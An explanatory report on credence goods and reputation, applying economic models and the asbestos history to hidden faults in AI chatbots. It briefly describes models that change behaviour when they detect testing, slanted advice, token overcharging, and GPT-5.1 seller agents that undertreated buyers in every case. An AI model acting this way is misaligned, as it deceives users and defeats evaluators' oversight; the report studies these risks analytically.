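# Hidden product harms and AI: when reputation fails to punish what buyers cannot see

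## What buyers can and cannot observe about an AI system

Buyers give a seller reason to fix a fault by complaining, warning others and shopping elsewhere, but they do this only if they notice the fault. Economists have studied unnoticed faults since about 1970, mostly with car repairs, medicine and food in mind, and the same problem now arises with AI systems. The systems in question are mainly large language models, which generate the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Users see the replies but very little of what goes into them.

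Reputational selection is the process by which lost customers, bad press and public anger make some AI traits rarer and leave others in place. If the public punishes only what it sees, the traits that survive are roughly the ones nobody sees, though a trait can be hidden in several ways. A fault may come out in the first week of use, after thirty years, or never, if users have only the replies to go on.

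### Search, experience and credence qualities

In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can judge before purchase, from experience qualities, which a buyer can judge only through use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives as examples clothes, which a shopper can try on, and wine, which has to be opened first. A chatbot's subscription price is a search quality, and so is its speed if the firm offers a free trial. Whether the code it writes will run is an experience quality, because the user has to run it to find out. Nelson's later paper, *Advertising as Information*, added that advertising gives buyers direct information about search qualities. Buyers would spot a false claim about price or speed before paying, so a seller has little to gain by making one.

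Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge reliably even after use. Their typical example was repairs. A later paper, *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, gives the case of brake shoes. New ones work just as well whether or not the old ones had worn out, so the buyer cannot tell from using them whether the replacement was needed. Nor does a bad outcome prove bad service. A wisdom tooth that was sound at the last check-up may later start to hurt even if the dentist did not skimp. For AI, *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, gives the example of a legal or medical recommendation that persuades a layperson but is wrong.

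The three classes fit individual qualities better than whole products, because a single chatbot has qualities from all three. Zhang and colleagues note that users can usually observe price, interface and speed, but often cannot verify reliability even after use.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) treats reliability as an experience quality, one that users can learn through use. This user study simulates George Akerlof's "market for lemons", where bad products crowd out good ones because buyers cannot tell them apart. Some participants must learn the quality of AI systems over repeated trials, without a label. *Algorithmic advice as a credence good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that such learning comes easily. Its 1,263 participants performed an estimation task with advice from an algorithm and could not verify how good the algorithm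 was. Explaining how it worked helped them recognise its bias but made their decisions markedly worse. Seeing the correct answer after every round improved their decisions.

This was one task in one online experiment, but the last result suggests that feedback can move a credence quality closer to an experience quality. The same trait may therefore belong in different classes for different users. A programmer with good tests finds out within minutes that an answer was wrong, while someone who asks about a rash that then clears up by itself may never find out.

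Zhang and colleagues put the effect on demand into a formula. Take two models, one more reliable but slower. Let *v* be the value to a user of the reliable model's fewer errors, *ℓ* the cost to the user of its slowness, and *λ* the share of users who can understand evidence of reliability. Everybody notices the slowness, but only the share *λ* gives any credit for the reliability, so the average advantage that buyers perceive is

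Δ = *λv* − *ℓ*

whereas the advantage they would actually enjoy is *v* − *ℓ*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *v* is 10, *ℓ* is 3 and one user in five understands the evidence. The reliable model is better by 7, but on average it looks worse by 1, and at equal prices it gets less than half the market. The assumption that the other four users give reliability no weight at all is harsh, since many people go by a brand name or a review. Softening it shrinks the gap without closing it, unless the brands and reviews themselves track reliability.

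### Two senses of "credence good"

Economists use the term "credence goods" in two senses, and *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) describes a more or less separate literature on each.

A buyer of repairs sees the result but does not know what service she needed. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses the example of a garage. A customer whose car runs after the repair cannot tell whether it needed the new engine he paid for or only an adjustment. The mechanic can cheat him by doing too little (undertreatment), doing too much (overtreatment), or billing for work he never did (overcharging).

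Some sellers cheat when buyers cannot detect it, but many do not. Kerschbamer and Sutter report a field experiment with 348 undercover taxi rides in Athens, in which passengers took the same route at nearly the same time and varied only how well they seemed to know the city and its fares. Drivers overcharged English-speaking passengers on 23% of rides and Greek-speaking passengers on 6%. On the other 77% of rides with English-speaking passengers, drivers charged the correct price for the route they had taken, although they were unlikely to see the passenger again. The opportunity to cheat undetected is therefore weak evidence that a particular seller cheats, including when that seller is an AI firm.

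AI providers already have an opportunity of this kind. They commonly charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model produces. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that the same string of letters can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens and the provider might report four. The user would see the same word but pay double. The paper demonstrates an incentive and a workable method, but does not show that any provider has done this. It also cites work on auditing for a related trick, in which the provider runs a cheaper model than the one it bills for. In the garage's terms, that is overcharging if the cheaper model was good enough for the task and undertreatment if it was not.

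With goods like organic food, the buyer knows what she wants but cannot find out at reasonable cost whether she got it. Dulleck and colleagues list dolphin-friendly tuna and low-emission electricity alongside organic food. The buyer cannot tell by taste, for example, whether dolphins were harmed in catching the tuna.

Most worries about hidden traits in AI concern dispositions, and these fit the organic-food sense better. A disposition is a stable tendency of an AI model to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A model can have a tendency to invent a source when it has none, or to favour one company's products, even when nobody is asking the sort of question that brings the tendency out. A user who asks for honest advice knows what she wants, but the reply is only one sample of the model's behaviour. She cannot tell from it whether the model would have advised her differently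 had another company's product been the better buy. Zhang and colleagues also note that an AI platform may not tailor its treatment to the individual as a doctor or mechanic does.

The comparison with organic food is imperfect because a model's disposition is probably harder to certify. An inspector can watch how a farmer grows food, but a disposition is partly what the model would do in circumstances that have not yet come up. An AI system may also resemble a repair shop when it decides for itself how much work a task needs and the user pays for all of it.

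A disposition is even harder to see when it rarely affects behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation out of a thousand. A user who has a hundred conversations with it has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of encountering the misbehaviour at least once. Together, a million such users would encounter it about 100,000 times, so newspapers are likely to report a gross lapse that anyone would recognise. A mild lapse may go unreported however often it happens, because each reply looks ordinary and no single user can compare the conversations that would reveal the pattern.

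Dulleck and colleagues tested the effect of reputation directly in a laboratory market for credence goods, in the repair sense, with 936 participants. In some versions, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but this had little effect on how much of the possible gains from trade participants realised. They contrast this with earlier experiments on experience goods by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which reputation did help. Buyers in the credence market at least learned whether the treatment had solved their problem, which is more than users of a chatbot with a hidden bias learn, so reputation is unlikely to work better for such chatbots. However, reputation in the experiment consisted only of each buyer's own memory of a seller, whereas AI companies also face press coverage and pooled complaints.

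### Hidden for good, or only for a time

A latent defect is a fault present at sale whose harm shows only later, often after many sales. It is easy to confuse with a credence quality because buyers can see neither on the day of purchase. Time is enough to reveal a latent defect, though people may be harmed in the meantime, whereas a credence quality may never come to light unless somebody investigates.

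The best-known hidden product harms are mainly latent defects. Asbestos, a mineral that builders used for insulation, causes disease decades after people breathe it in. Cigarettes also take many years to make most of their victims ill. Vioxx, a painkiller, raised the risk of heart attack, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after about five years of sales. None of the three is purely a latent defect, since individual smokers or patients often could not tell what had caused their illness. Still, researchers could count how many people fell ill.

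The historical cases show how long a harmful product can sell before the harm becomes undeniable, and the theory of credence goods explains how a flaw might never be noticed at all. Some AI faults are latent defects in the ordinary sense. Zhang and colleagues mention a programming solution that fails only in edge cases, and such code may run for a long time before an unusual input breaks it. Asbestos is a fair comparison for faults like this. It may be too optimistic a comparison for a slight bias in a chatbot's advice, which may never produce anything as visible as an illness. The historical cases are also a skewed sample, because they include only harms that somebody discovered.

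### What reputation can act on

Suppose a chatbot flatters its users so heavily that they complain. The firm may withdraw the model, lose sales as customers leave, or retrain the model to flatter less. People describe each of these as "the market punishing" a bad AI system, but one can happen without the others. A firm can withdraw a model and train its successor in the same way, with the same result. Customers can switch to a rival whose model flatters just as much, which leaves the trait as common as before. Even a large loss of sales changes little if the firm cannot tell which trait drove customers away.

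Training a trait away is the most direct remedy, but training that starts from complaints is biased towards removing traits that users can recognise. If users object to fawning but cannot detect bad advice, the firm has more reason to give the model a pleasant, candid manner than to improve its advice. The essay *reasons not to trust ai* argues that when a person seems trustworthy, that is some evidence that they are, partly because most people get nervous when they lie. Developers train AI systems to appear trustworthy, and there is no reason to expect the same giveaways from an AI system, so its sincere manner is weaker evidence than a person's and a poor guide to the qualities users cannot observe.

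Six traits of a chatbot sort roughly as follows.

| Trait | Kind of quality | What the user can tell | Likely pressure from buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Search, given a free trial | How long a reply takes | Strong |
| Tone | Experience | Whether replies are curt, warm or fawning | Strong, though some users like flattery |
| Errors the user can check | Experience | That the code crashes or the sum is wrong | Strong |
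| Errors the user cannot check | Credence, sometimes a latent defect | Little, unless harm follows and the user connects it with the reply | Weak or late |
| Slanted advice | Credence | That the advice sounds reasonable | Weak |
| Behaviour that changes under test | Credence | How the model treats this user, but not how it treated the testers | Weak |

What buyers can observe depends on who they are. A lawyer can look up a citation that her client would take on faith. Slanted advice, meaning recommendations that quietly favour some product or party, is hard for almost everyone to detect because each reply can look sound on its own. Buyers who cannot judge a quality themselves rely on experts to test it, but the experts' results may also be unreliable if a model has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it is probably being tested, and changes its behaviour.

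Visibility is only one of the checks that a harmful trait has to slip past. Even when users or outside experts can in principle see the fault, reputational selection removes it only if several other things hold:

- The firm must expect to lose more from departing customers than it gains from keeping the flaw.
- The detection lag, the time between the first sale of a flawed product and public discovery of the flaw, must be short enough for the discovery to matter to the people making decisions.
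- Traceability, the chance that people who notice a harm correctly tie it to the product that caused it, must be high enough for blame to land on the right firm.
- Someone other than the seller must be able to obtain the evidence, and the tests behind it must measure how the product behaves in ordinary use.
- The harm must fall on counterparties, the customers, suppliers, employees and investors who deal with the firm, or else those people must care enough about harmed third parties to act for them.

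## Calculating whether lost customers outweigh the gain from a hidden flaw

A firm that cares only about profit will keep a hidden flaw if it gains more from the flaw than it expects to lose from customers discovering it. The gain may be a commission on slanted recommendations or the money saved on testing and retraining. The expected loss is the business of customers who would leave, reduced to account for the chance that nobody finds out and the years that pass before somebody does. Economists worked out most of this comparison for ordinary goods between 1970 and 1983.

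### Why a seller at the competitive price cheats

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how buyers' ignorance can drive good products off the market. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all used cars are sound and worth $8,000 to their owners, and half are lemons worth $2,000. Buyers would pay $1,000 more than the owner's value for either kind, but they cannot tell the two apart, so they will offer at most $6,000 for a car picked at random. Owners of sound cars won't sell at that price, and once buyers realise that only lemons are for sale, they will offer at most $3,000. No sound cars are sold, even though each sale would have left both buyer and seller better off.

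The car owners in Akerlof's model have no influence over quality, but an AI developer chooses how much to spend on testing and retraining, and it hopes to sell to the same customers next year. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the prospect of repeat sales is enough to keep a seller honest. They left out the courts and assumed that managers put no value on honesty for its own sake. Buyers in their model cannot see quality above some minimum before they pay, but discover it after one period of use. If a firm cheats one buyer, all the others know by the next period and never forget, and the firm cannot start again under a new name.

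Even under nearly ideal conditions, reputation fails to prevent cheating at the competitive price. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* (Rasmusen and Perri, 2001) has the version of the algebra that is easiest to follow. Suppose that a good product costs $10 to make and a shoddy one $6, that each firm sells one unit a year, and that the discount rate is 10%, so that $1.10 next year is worth $1 today. Competition pushes the price of the good product down to its cost, $10, so an honest firm earns no profit in any year. A firm that sells the shoddy product at the same price earns $4 before buyers catch on. It then loses all its customers, but honest sales to them would have earned nothing. Every firm therefore has a reason to cheat. Buyers who understand this will pay only for the minimum quality, so no firm supplies the good product, even though buyers might gladly have paid what it costs.

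Now raise the price to $10.40. An honest firm earns 40 cents a year indefinitely, a stream worth $4 today. A cheat earns $4.40 once, at the end of the year, which is also worth $4 today. At any higher price honesty is the better bet. If *P* is the price and *H* and *L* are the costs of high and low quality, honesty requires

*P* − *H* ≥ *r*(*H* − *L*)

where *r* is the discount rate. This margin is the quality premium, the profit above cost that a seller keeps only while buyers trust it. Klein and Leffler compare it to "protection money" that consumers pay to make the seller keep its promise. The higher price also tempts the cheat, who collects the extra 40 cents too, but collects it only once.

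A cheating firm might try to sell far more than usual in that one period. Klein and Leffler allow for this and find that a high enough premium still deters cheating unless the firm can expand enormously. At a real interest rate of 5%, the extra output would have to exceed 20 times an honest firm's sales. Software is easy to copy, so an AI firm could expand faster than a factory, but expanding that much would still take a great deal of computing power and many new customers.

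A price above cost normally attracts rivals who undercut it. In this market, buyers would take a lower price as a sign that the seller had too little to lose, and would stay away. Klein and Leffler argue that firms compete instead by spending on things that lose their value if the firm loses its good name, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one particular shop. Rasmusen and Perri object that the original model doesn't force firms to spend their profits this way, so the profits could persist. They explain the spending by adding firms to the model whose costs differ in ways buyers cannot observe, and in their account too, an honest firm has something to lose.

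An AI company's best hostage is probably its brand and the customers it brings. Its data centres are a weaker hostage than their price suggests, because another firm could rent them and run different models on them. Klein and Leffler also point out that a firm expecting its sales to grow needs a smaller premium today, because it has more future business to lose. That should make a fast-growing AI firm more careful than its current profits alone would suggest, provided its managers expect to still be there when the growth comes.

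The argument fails if everyone knows when the firm will stop selling. In the last period the firm has no future sales to protect, so it cheats, and buyers foresee this. Honesty in the period before therefore can't win it later sales, so it cheats then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain end date can prevent this. A firm whose managers think it may fail within a year is close to its last period, even if its customers don't know it, so the managers will find a hidden flaw more attractive.

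Buyers in this model are never fooled, because they know the sellers' costs, work out who has a reason to cheat, and refuse to pay for quality they will not get. The model can therefore explain why a market fails to supply a hidden quality, but not why millions of people buy a product they wrongly believe is safe. Explaining that requires buyers who misjudge either the seller's incentives or their own ability to find out whether it is safe.

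### What slow discovery does to the premium

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) starts from the short-run gains sellers can make by cutting quality before buyers notice. High-quality goods must sell above cost to make this unattractive, and the premium also repays honest sellers for what they invested in building a reputation. The longer buyers take to notice, the more sellers gain from cutting quality, and the larger the premium must be. In the $10 example, if buyers needed five years instead of one to discover the shoddy product, the margin would have to rise from $0.40 to about $2.44.

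Klein and Leffler note that the required premium can exceed what the extra quality is worth to buyers, in which case firms supply only the minimum quality. The premium also rises if buyers forget past cheating, if new buyers who have not heard about it keep arriving, or if news of it spreads poorly. A chatbot's users include many newcomers, few of whom read about the failings of earlier versions.

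Shapiro's *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982) showed that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards high quality after a delay. His argument and Klein and Leffler's both assume that buyers eventually learn a product's quality, and Klein and Leffler explicitly treat quality as an experience characteristic in Nelson's sense. Buyers may never discover a credence quality, so a usable condition must include the probability of discovery as well as its timing.

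### A condition for honesty

The condition below is this report's own simplification. It uses six quantities:

- *m* is the yearly profit from honest business.
- *g* is the extra yearly profit from the flaw.
- *T* is the detection lag in years.
- *q* is the chance that anyone ever traces the flaw to the firm, which requires both that somebody notices the harm and that they blame the right product.
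- *s* is the share of the firm's business that then leaves for good.
- *r* is the discount rate.

The firm removes the flaw when the public discovers it, so the extra profit stops at that point.

A profit of one dollar a year for ever is worth 1/*r* today. If the payments begin only after *T* years, they are worth e^(−*rT*)/*r*, where e^(−*rT*) is today's value of a dollar received *T* years from now. If the flaw never came to light, it would be worth *g*/*r*. With probability *q* it does come to light and the firm forgoes everything it would have earned from it after year *T*, so the expected gain is

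(*g*/*r*) × (1 − *q*e^(−*rT*))

Discovery also costs the firm a share *s* of its honest profit from year *T* onwards. The expected loss is

(*m*/*r*) × *qs*e^(−*rT*)

Honesty pays if the loss is at least as large as the gain. Cancelling 1/*r* and rearranging gives

*m*/*g* ≥ (1 − *q*e^(−*rT*)) / (*qs*e^(−*rT*))

The right-hand side is the number of dollars of honest profit the firm must have at stake for each dollar the flaw brings in. When this number is small, reputation deters easily. At the competitive price *m* is zero, so the condition fails for any profitable flaw that buyers take time to find, as Klein and Leffler found.

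| Case | *T* | *q* | *s* | *m*/*g* needed at *r* = 10% | *m*/*g* needed at *r* = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, certain discovery | 1 year | 1 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.030 |
| Slow, doubtful discovery | 5 years | 0.2 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 9.6 |
| Certain discovery after decades | 30 years | 1 | 1 | 19.1 | 1.5 |

The first case is close to the textbook one. Rasmusen and Perri's algebra gives exactly 0.10 for it, and the condition above gives a slightly different figure because it compounds interest continuously rather than once a year. A firm with an honest profit of $100 million a year would need a flaw worth more than about $950 million a year for cheating to be more profitable than honesty. Few flaws are that lucrative, so firms rarely keep a flaw if customers will notice it within months and leave.

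In the second case, the same firm would gain from any flaw worth more than about $6.9 million a year. Most of the difference comes from the low chance of tracing. If discovery were certain after five years and all customers then left, the required ratio would be only 0.65. Lowering *q* to one in five raises it to 7.2, and if half the customers stay, it doubles to 14.5. Faster discovery would lower the ratio only to 8, even if the one flaw in five that is ever discovered were found on the first day, because the other four would go on earning indefinitely.

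The third case, roughly that of asbestos, depends on how heavily the firm discounts the future. At 10% a year, a dollar lost in thirty years counts for about five cents today, so a flaw worth more than about 5% of honest profit pays even though discovery is certain and ruinous. At 3%, the flaw would have to be worth more than about two-thirds of honest profit. If honest profit and the gain from the flaw both grow by 5% a year, a firm that discounts at 10% behaves like one that discounts at 5%, and the threshold rises to about 29% of honest profit. A manager who expects to leave in four years may ignore year thirty, whatever discount rate the firm uses.

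The condition leaves out fines, damages and the loss of staff, which would also deter cheating. It assumes that lost customers never return, which overstates the penalty. The value of *s* also depends on rivals, because customers have little reason to leave if every other chatbot has the same flaw. Finally, the calculation assumes that the firm knows about the flaw, but an AI developer may be unaware of a disposition that its training produced. In that case *g* is mainly the yearly cost of looking for such flaws and removing them, and the condition can be used to judge whether the search is worth paying for, though a developer that decides against it may never discover the flaws.

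Reputation can reward quality even when buyers can assess it only imperfectly after use. In Rogerson's model (*Reputation and Product Quality*, 1983), high-quality firms end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. This requires low quality to cause more dissatisfaction on average, as an unreliable chatbot probably does over many users. But a chatbot that steers people towards a slightly worse insurance policy may leave them just as content as an honest one would, in which case it would not lose customers this way.

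### Testing reputation in the laboratory

A laboratory market let Dulleck and colleagues vary one influence on honesty while holding the others fixed, which researchers can seldom do with real firms. Each buyer had either a serious or a minor problem, with equal probability, and only the seller knew which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and solved only the minor problem, whereas an expensive one cost 6 and solved both. A successful treatment was worth 10 points to the buyer, minus the seller's price, and a failed one was worth nothing. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points. Participants played 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers, and sellers set their own prices between 1 and 11 points.

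Four rules could each be on or off, which made sixteen conditions:

- Under liability, the seller had to supply a treatment that solved the problem.
- Under verifiability, the seller could charge only for the treatment actually supplied.
- Under reputation, buyers could recognise the sellers they had met before.
- Under competition, buyers could choose among the four sellers.

Outside the laboratory, liability is a legal duty to remedy a harm, whether or not the buyer could have foreseen it. Liability in the experiment was stricter because it made undertreatment impossible.

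Standard theory predicts that either liability or verifiability alone makes the market work perfectly, and that trade stops when liability, verifiability and competition are all absent. It also predicts that reputation changes nothing in most conditions. Everyone knew the game would end after round 16, so sellers should have no reason to be honest in that round, and therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The table shows eight of the sixteen conditions. Undertreatment is the share of buyers with a serious problem who received the cheap treatment.

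| Rules in force | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Buyers' average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 1.00 |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 0.75 |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 1.21 |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 0.94 |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 1.06 |
| Verifiability and reputation | 60% | 38% | 1.53 |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 2.12 |
| Liability and reputation | 76% | Impossible | 2.24 |

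Without liability, buyers in all of these conditions would have earned more on average by staying out of the market and collecting 1.6. Adding reputation to the unprotected market brought in more buyers, but sellers did not treat them any better. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that being able to recognise a seller may have made buyers too trusting. The only visible improvement was in billing, where the share of cases in which a seller supplied the cheap treatment but charged for the expensive one fell from 88% to 62%.

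This does not fit a simple rule that reputation prevents any harm buyers can see. A buyer whose serious problem remained unsolved knew that the seller had undertreated her, but she could not tell whether a high charge was justified. Perhaps sellers found it cheaper to please her with a lower bill than with a treatment that cost them 4 points more. Reputation seemed to reduce undertreatment when combined with verifiability, from 60% to 38%. That difference is not statistically significant in a direct comparison, though a regression over all the conditions shows an effect in the same direction.

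Liability raised trade from 45% to 82% and doubled buyers' average profit. Part of this was built into the design, because sellers could not undertreat, and no actual court enforces a duty so completely. Buyers also paid more with liability, an average of 7.77 compared with 7.08 without it. But they were free to choose whether to trade, and many more did so once they knew the treatment would work.

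Competition lowered prices and increased trade without making sellers more honest. *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026), a theoretical paper, helps explain when competition might do better. In its model, prices are fixed and buyers see a noisy signal of each seller's quality before choosing. Skimping is less rewarding when there are more sellers, because a lower-quality product is less likely to give the best signal. But if the signals are too noisy, no trade takes place, no matter how many sellers there are. People do buy chatbots whose dispositions they cannot judge, presumably because they can judge enough of the other qualities. The result suggests that five more AI companies would do little to improve the hidden qualities unless somebody also improved the signal.

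In the unprotected market, 27% of sellers supplied the right treatment in all 16 rounds, although cheating would often have earned them more. Klein and Leffler's assumption that managers put no value on honesty is therefore too pessimistic about people, and the condition above is too pessimistic in the same way. The condition describes the pressure on a firm but does not predict what every firm will do.

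Huck, Lünser and Tyran found that reputation helps in an experience-goods market. Their market closely resembles that of Dulleck and colleagues, except that every buyer needs the high quality. A seller who supplies the low quality is therefore caught every time, and *q* in the condition is 1. In Dulleck and colleagues' credence market, a seller who always supplies the cheap treatment satisfies half his customers, because half of them need nothing more. Dulleck and colleagues offer this difference as one possible reason why reputation had a large effect in the earlier experiments and a small one in theirs.

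### When the buyers and sellers are AI agents

AI systems may soon do some of the buying and selling. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran the same credence-goods market with agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in all eight roles. The treatments cost 2 and 6, a solved problem was again worth 10, and buyers who stayed out received 1.6. The payoffs differed only in that a seller without customers earned nothing. Erlei and Meub gave the sellers either no objective or an instruction to maximise their own payoff, care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or maximise the total payoff of both. They simulated 15 markets of 16 rounds for each combination of rules.

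When the agents met only once and no rule restrained the sellers, buyer agents avoided all sellers except those instructed to maximise the total payoff, which charged very low prices. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers entered the market. The results below are for markets with competition but neither liability nor verifiability, with human figures from Dulleck and colleagues for comparison. Each pair gives the result without reputation, then with it.

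| Sellers | Undertreatment | Buyer's profit per round | Seller's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73%, 64% | 1.21, 0.94 | 2.36, 2.65 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100%, 87% | 1.61, 2.87 | 2.04, 2.17 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100%, 100% | 2.50, 0.87 | 1.31, 1.57 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2%, 5% | 5.55, 4.42 | −0.01, 0.93 |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6%, 3% | 6.23, 6.42 | −0.82, −1.06 |

Reputation had no consistent effect on buyers' profit. It raised profit by more than three-quarters when sellers had no stated objective, and cut it by about two-thirds when sellers had instructions to maximise their own payoff. In the second case buyers earned well below the 1.6 they could have had by staying out. Erlei and Meub observed that buyer agents responded mainly to prices. They kept trading once prices were low enough, even with identifiable sellers that undertreated at every opportunity.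 If many people let such agents shop for them, *s* could be close to zero for any flaw that comes with a discount.

A one-sentence instruction to the sellers affected undertreatment far more than reputation did, moving it from nearly every case to almost none, a more extreme range than human sellers show. However, the instruction also reduced sellers' profits, which fell slightly below zero in the fairness condition without reputation. A firm that deploys selling agents would therefore have a financial reason to leave it out. The experiment covers one model in a stylised game, and the prompt told each agent to pretend to be a participant. Other models may behave differently, and so may this one with real customers.

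Sellers can benefit from telling a model to consider the buyer's interests if buyers can see the instruction. In an earlier study, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), human sellers could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. Participants met only once, so reputation had no effect. When buyers could see the objective, sellers whose model had to consider the buyer's interests won customers from both self-interested models and human sellers, and the market became much more efficient. When buyers could not see it, the gain disappeared. Disclosure turned a credence quality into something close to a search quality because the experimenter guaranteed that the stated objective was the real one. Erlei suggests that outside the laboratory, regulation may be needed to make such statements credible.

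### Private memory and public scandal

Reputation in these credence-goods experiments was only each buyer's private memory, so the experiments may understate what a public scandal would do.

A rough calculation with the numbers of Dulleck and colleagues shows how much it could matter whether one buyer or every buyer shuns a seller who cheats. In the version without competition, the computer pairs each seller with one of four buyers at random in every round. If a seller always charges 8 and treats buyers properly, his costs average 4, so each sale earns him 4, which is 2.4 more than he gets for not trading. Giving the cheap treatment to a buyer who needs the expensive one saves him another 4. If only that buyer shuns him afterwards, he loses a quarter of his remaining sales, and cheating is profitable in each of the last seven rounds. If all four buyers shun him, it is profitable only in the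 last two. The calculation ignores the unravelling that a known end date can cause, so it shows the size of the temptation more than what sellers would do.

There is less evidence on whether publicity helps in practice. Huck, Lünser and Tyran compared buyers who knew only their own history with a seller against buyers who knew the seller's whole record, and found no difference. But buyers in their market always knew when they had been cheated, so each buyer's own experience was already a good guide. Pooling records could matter more for credence goods, because the experiences of a thousand buyers might reveal a pattern that one buyer could not detect alone. Dulleck and colleagues leave this question open.

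Publicity most directly affects *s*, the share of business that leaves after discovery. It can also raise *q* and shorten *T* if news of one flaw prompts journalists and researchers to look for similar flaws elsewhere, but only after someone has found the first one. If a scandal in the second case above drove away every customer instead of half, the required ratio would fall from 14.5 to 7.2, and any flaw worth more than about 14% of honest profit would still be profitable.

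## Delay: asbestos and harm that appears decades later

By 1935, executives at Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, were discussing how to hide the dangers of their product. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1982. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar lost in 1982 was worth about one cent in 1935, and at 3% it was worth only about 25 cents.

Part of the delay was biological, because asbestos takes decades to make people ill. People caused the rest by ending studies too early, holding back results or never warning the workers. Most AI faults probably have no comparable delay before they cause harm, but people can be just as slow to look for them.

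### What doctors, manufacturers and workers knew

Asbestos is cheap, resists fire and is flexible enough to weave. American consumption rose from 20,400 tonnes in 1900 to 153,000 in 1920 and 660,000 in 1950, according to *Asbestos* (Flanagan, 2021), a US Geological Survey yearbook chapter.

Doctors were reporting harm for most of that time. *Coping with Insidious Injuries* (Calhoun and Hiller, 1988) dates the first reported case of asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs around inhaled fibres, to England in 1906. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* (Lemen and Landrigan, 2017) lists many later warnings. In 1918, a medical journal described X-ray changes in 15 people exposed to asbestos, and soon afterwards American and Canadian insurers began refusing to cover asbestos workers. A 1930 study of textile workers concluded that asbestos caused asbestosis and that employers could prevent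 it. In 1935, researchers found X-ray changes in 87% of American asbestos textile workers with more than 15 years in the industry.

Manufacturers followed this research closely. In 1935, Vandiver Brown, the general counsel of Johns-Manville, wrote to the president of the second-largest producer that "our interests are best served by having asbestosis receive the minimum of publicity". Calhoun and Hiller report that the industry repeatedly stopped its trade journal from printing adverse findings. It also paid for research at the Saranac Laboratories in New York State, on condition that the companies could approve each manuscript and decide whether to publish it.

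The letters of the 1930s show that executives knew about asbestosis, which medical journals already described. They are weaker evidence that executives knew about cancer. The first reports of lung cancer in people with asbestosis were just appearing, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, was not recognised in the medical literature until the 1940s. Executives no longer had this excuse by the 1950s. In 1956 the company's medical director recommended paying for cancer research to counter the unfavourable studies then circulating.

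The workers knew much less. Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. According to the Fifth Circuit appeal court's opinion in his lawsuit, *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), he knew the dust was bad for him but never realised it could cause a serious illness. He and his fellow workers told one another that it dissolved in the lungs. No doctor advised him to avoid the dust until 1964.

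Some of the reassurance came from honest studies in which most workers had not been in the trade long enough for disease to show. In 1938 the US Public Health Service proposed a tentative limit on asbestos dust after a study in which only 12% of the workers had been in the industry for more than ten years. The limit remained the standard recommendation for over 30 years. According to Lemen and Landrigan, a worker would see no dust in the air until the concentration reached four to eight times that limit. In 1945, a survey of insulation workers in naval shipyards found just three cases of asbestosis and described the work as relatively safe, although 95% of the men had done it for less than ten years. Asbestosis generally takes ten to twenty-five years or more to show, so the survey could reveal very little about the risk.

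### Calhoun and Hiller's insidious injuries

Calhoun and Hiller call an injury "insidious" when the link between its cause and its symptoms is obscure. They describe four features that can make it so:

- The injury appears only after a period of latency. A worker who felt well after ten years with asbestos had learned little about whether it would kill him.
- It strikes only some of the people exposed. Manufacturers could point to healthy workers and blame "individual susceptibilities" for the sick ones.
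- It raises the rate of a disease that also has other causes. An insulator with lung cancer had often smoked as well.
- The victims are scattered. A doctor in one town might see a single case and have no reason to suspect a pattern.

Asbestos has all four features. In the honesty condition, latency lengthens the detection lag, while the other features mainly lower the chance that anyone ever traces the harm. An injury can therefore be insidious even when it appears quickly. If a chatbot's slanted advice cost a small share of its users money within a week, the victims would still be scattered and have other explanations for their losses.

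### How a rare cancer gave asbestos away

It took two decades to prove that asbestos causes lung cancer. *Pott and the prospects for prevention*, a lecture on the causes of cancer, begins its account with a single case in a man with severe asbestosis, which Lynch and Smith reported in 1935 and which attracted little attention. In 1949, Merewether reported lung cancer in 13.2% of post-mortems on people with asbestosis, compared with 1.3% on people with silicosis, which is caused by silica dust. Doll settled the matter in 1955 by showing that men heavily exposed in an asbestos factory had died of lung cancer at ten times the normal rate.

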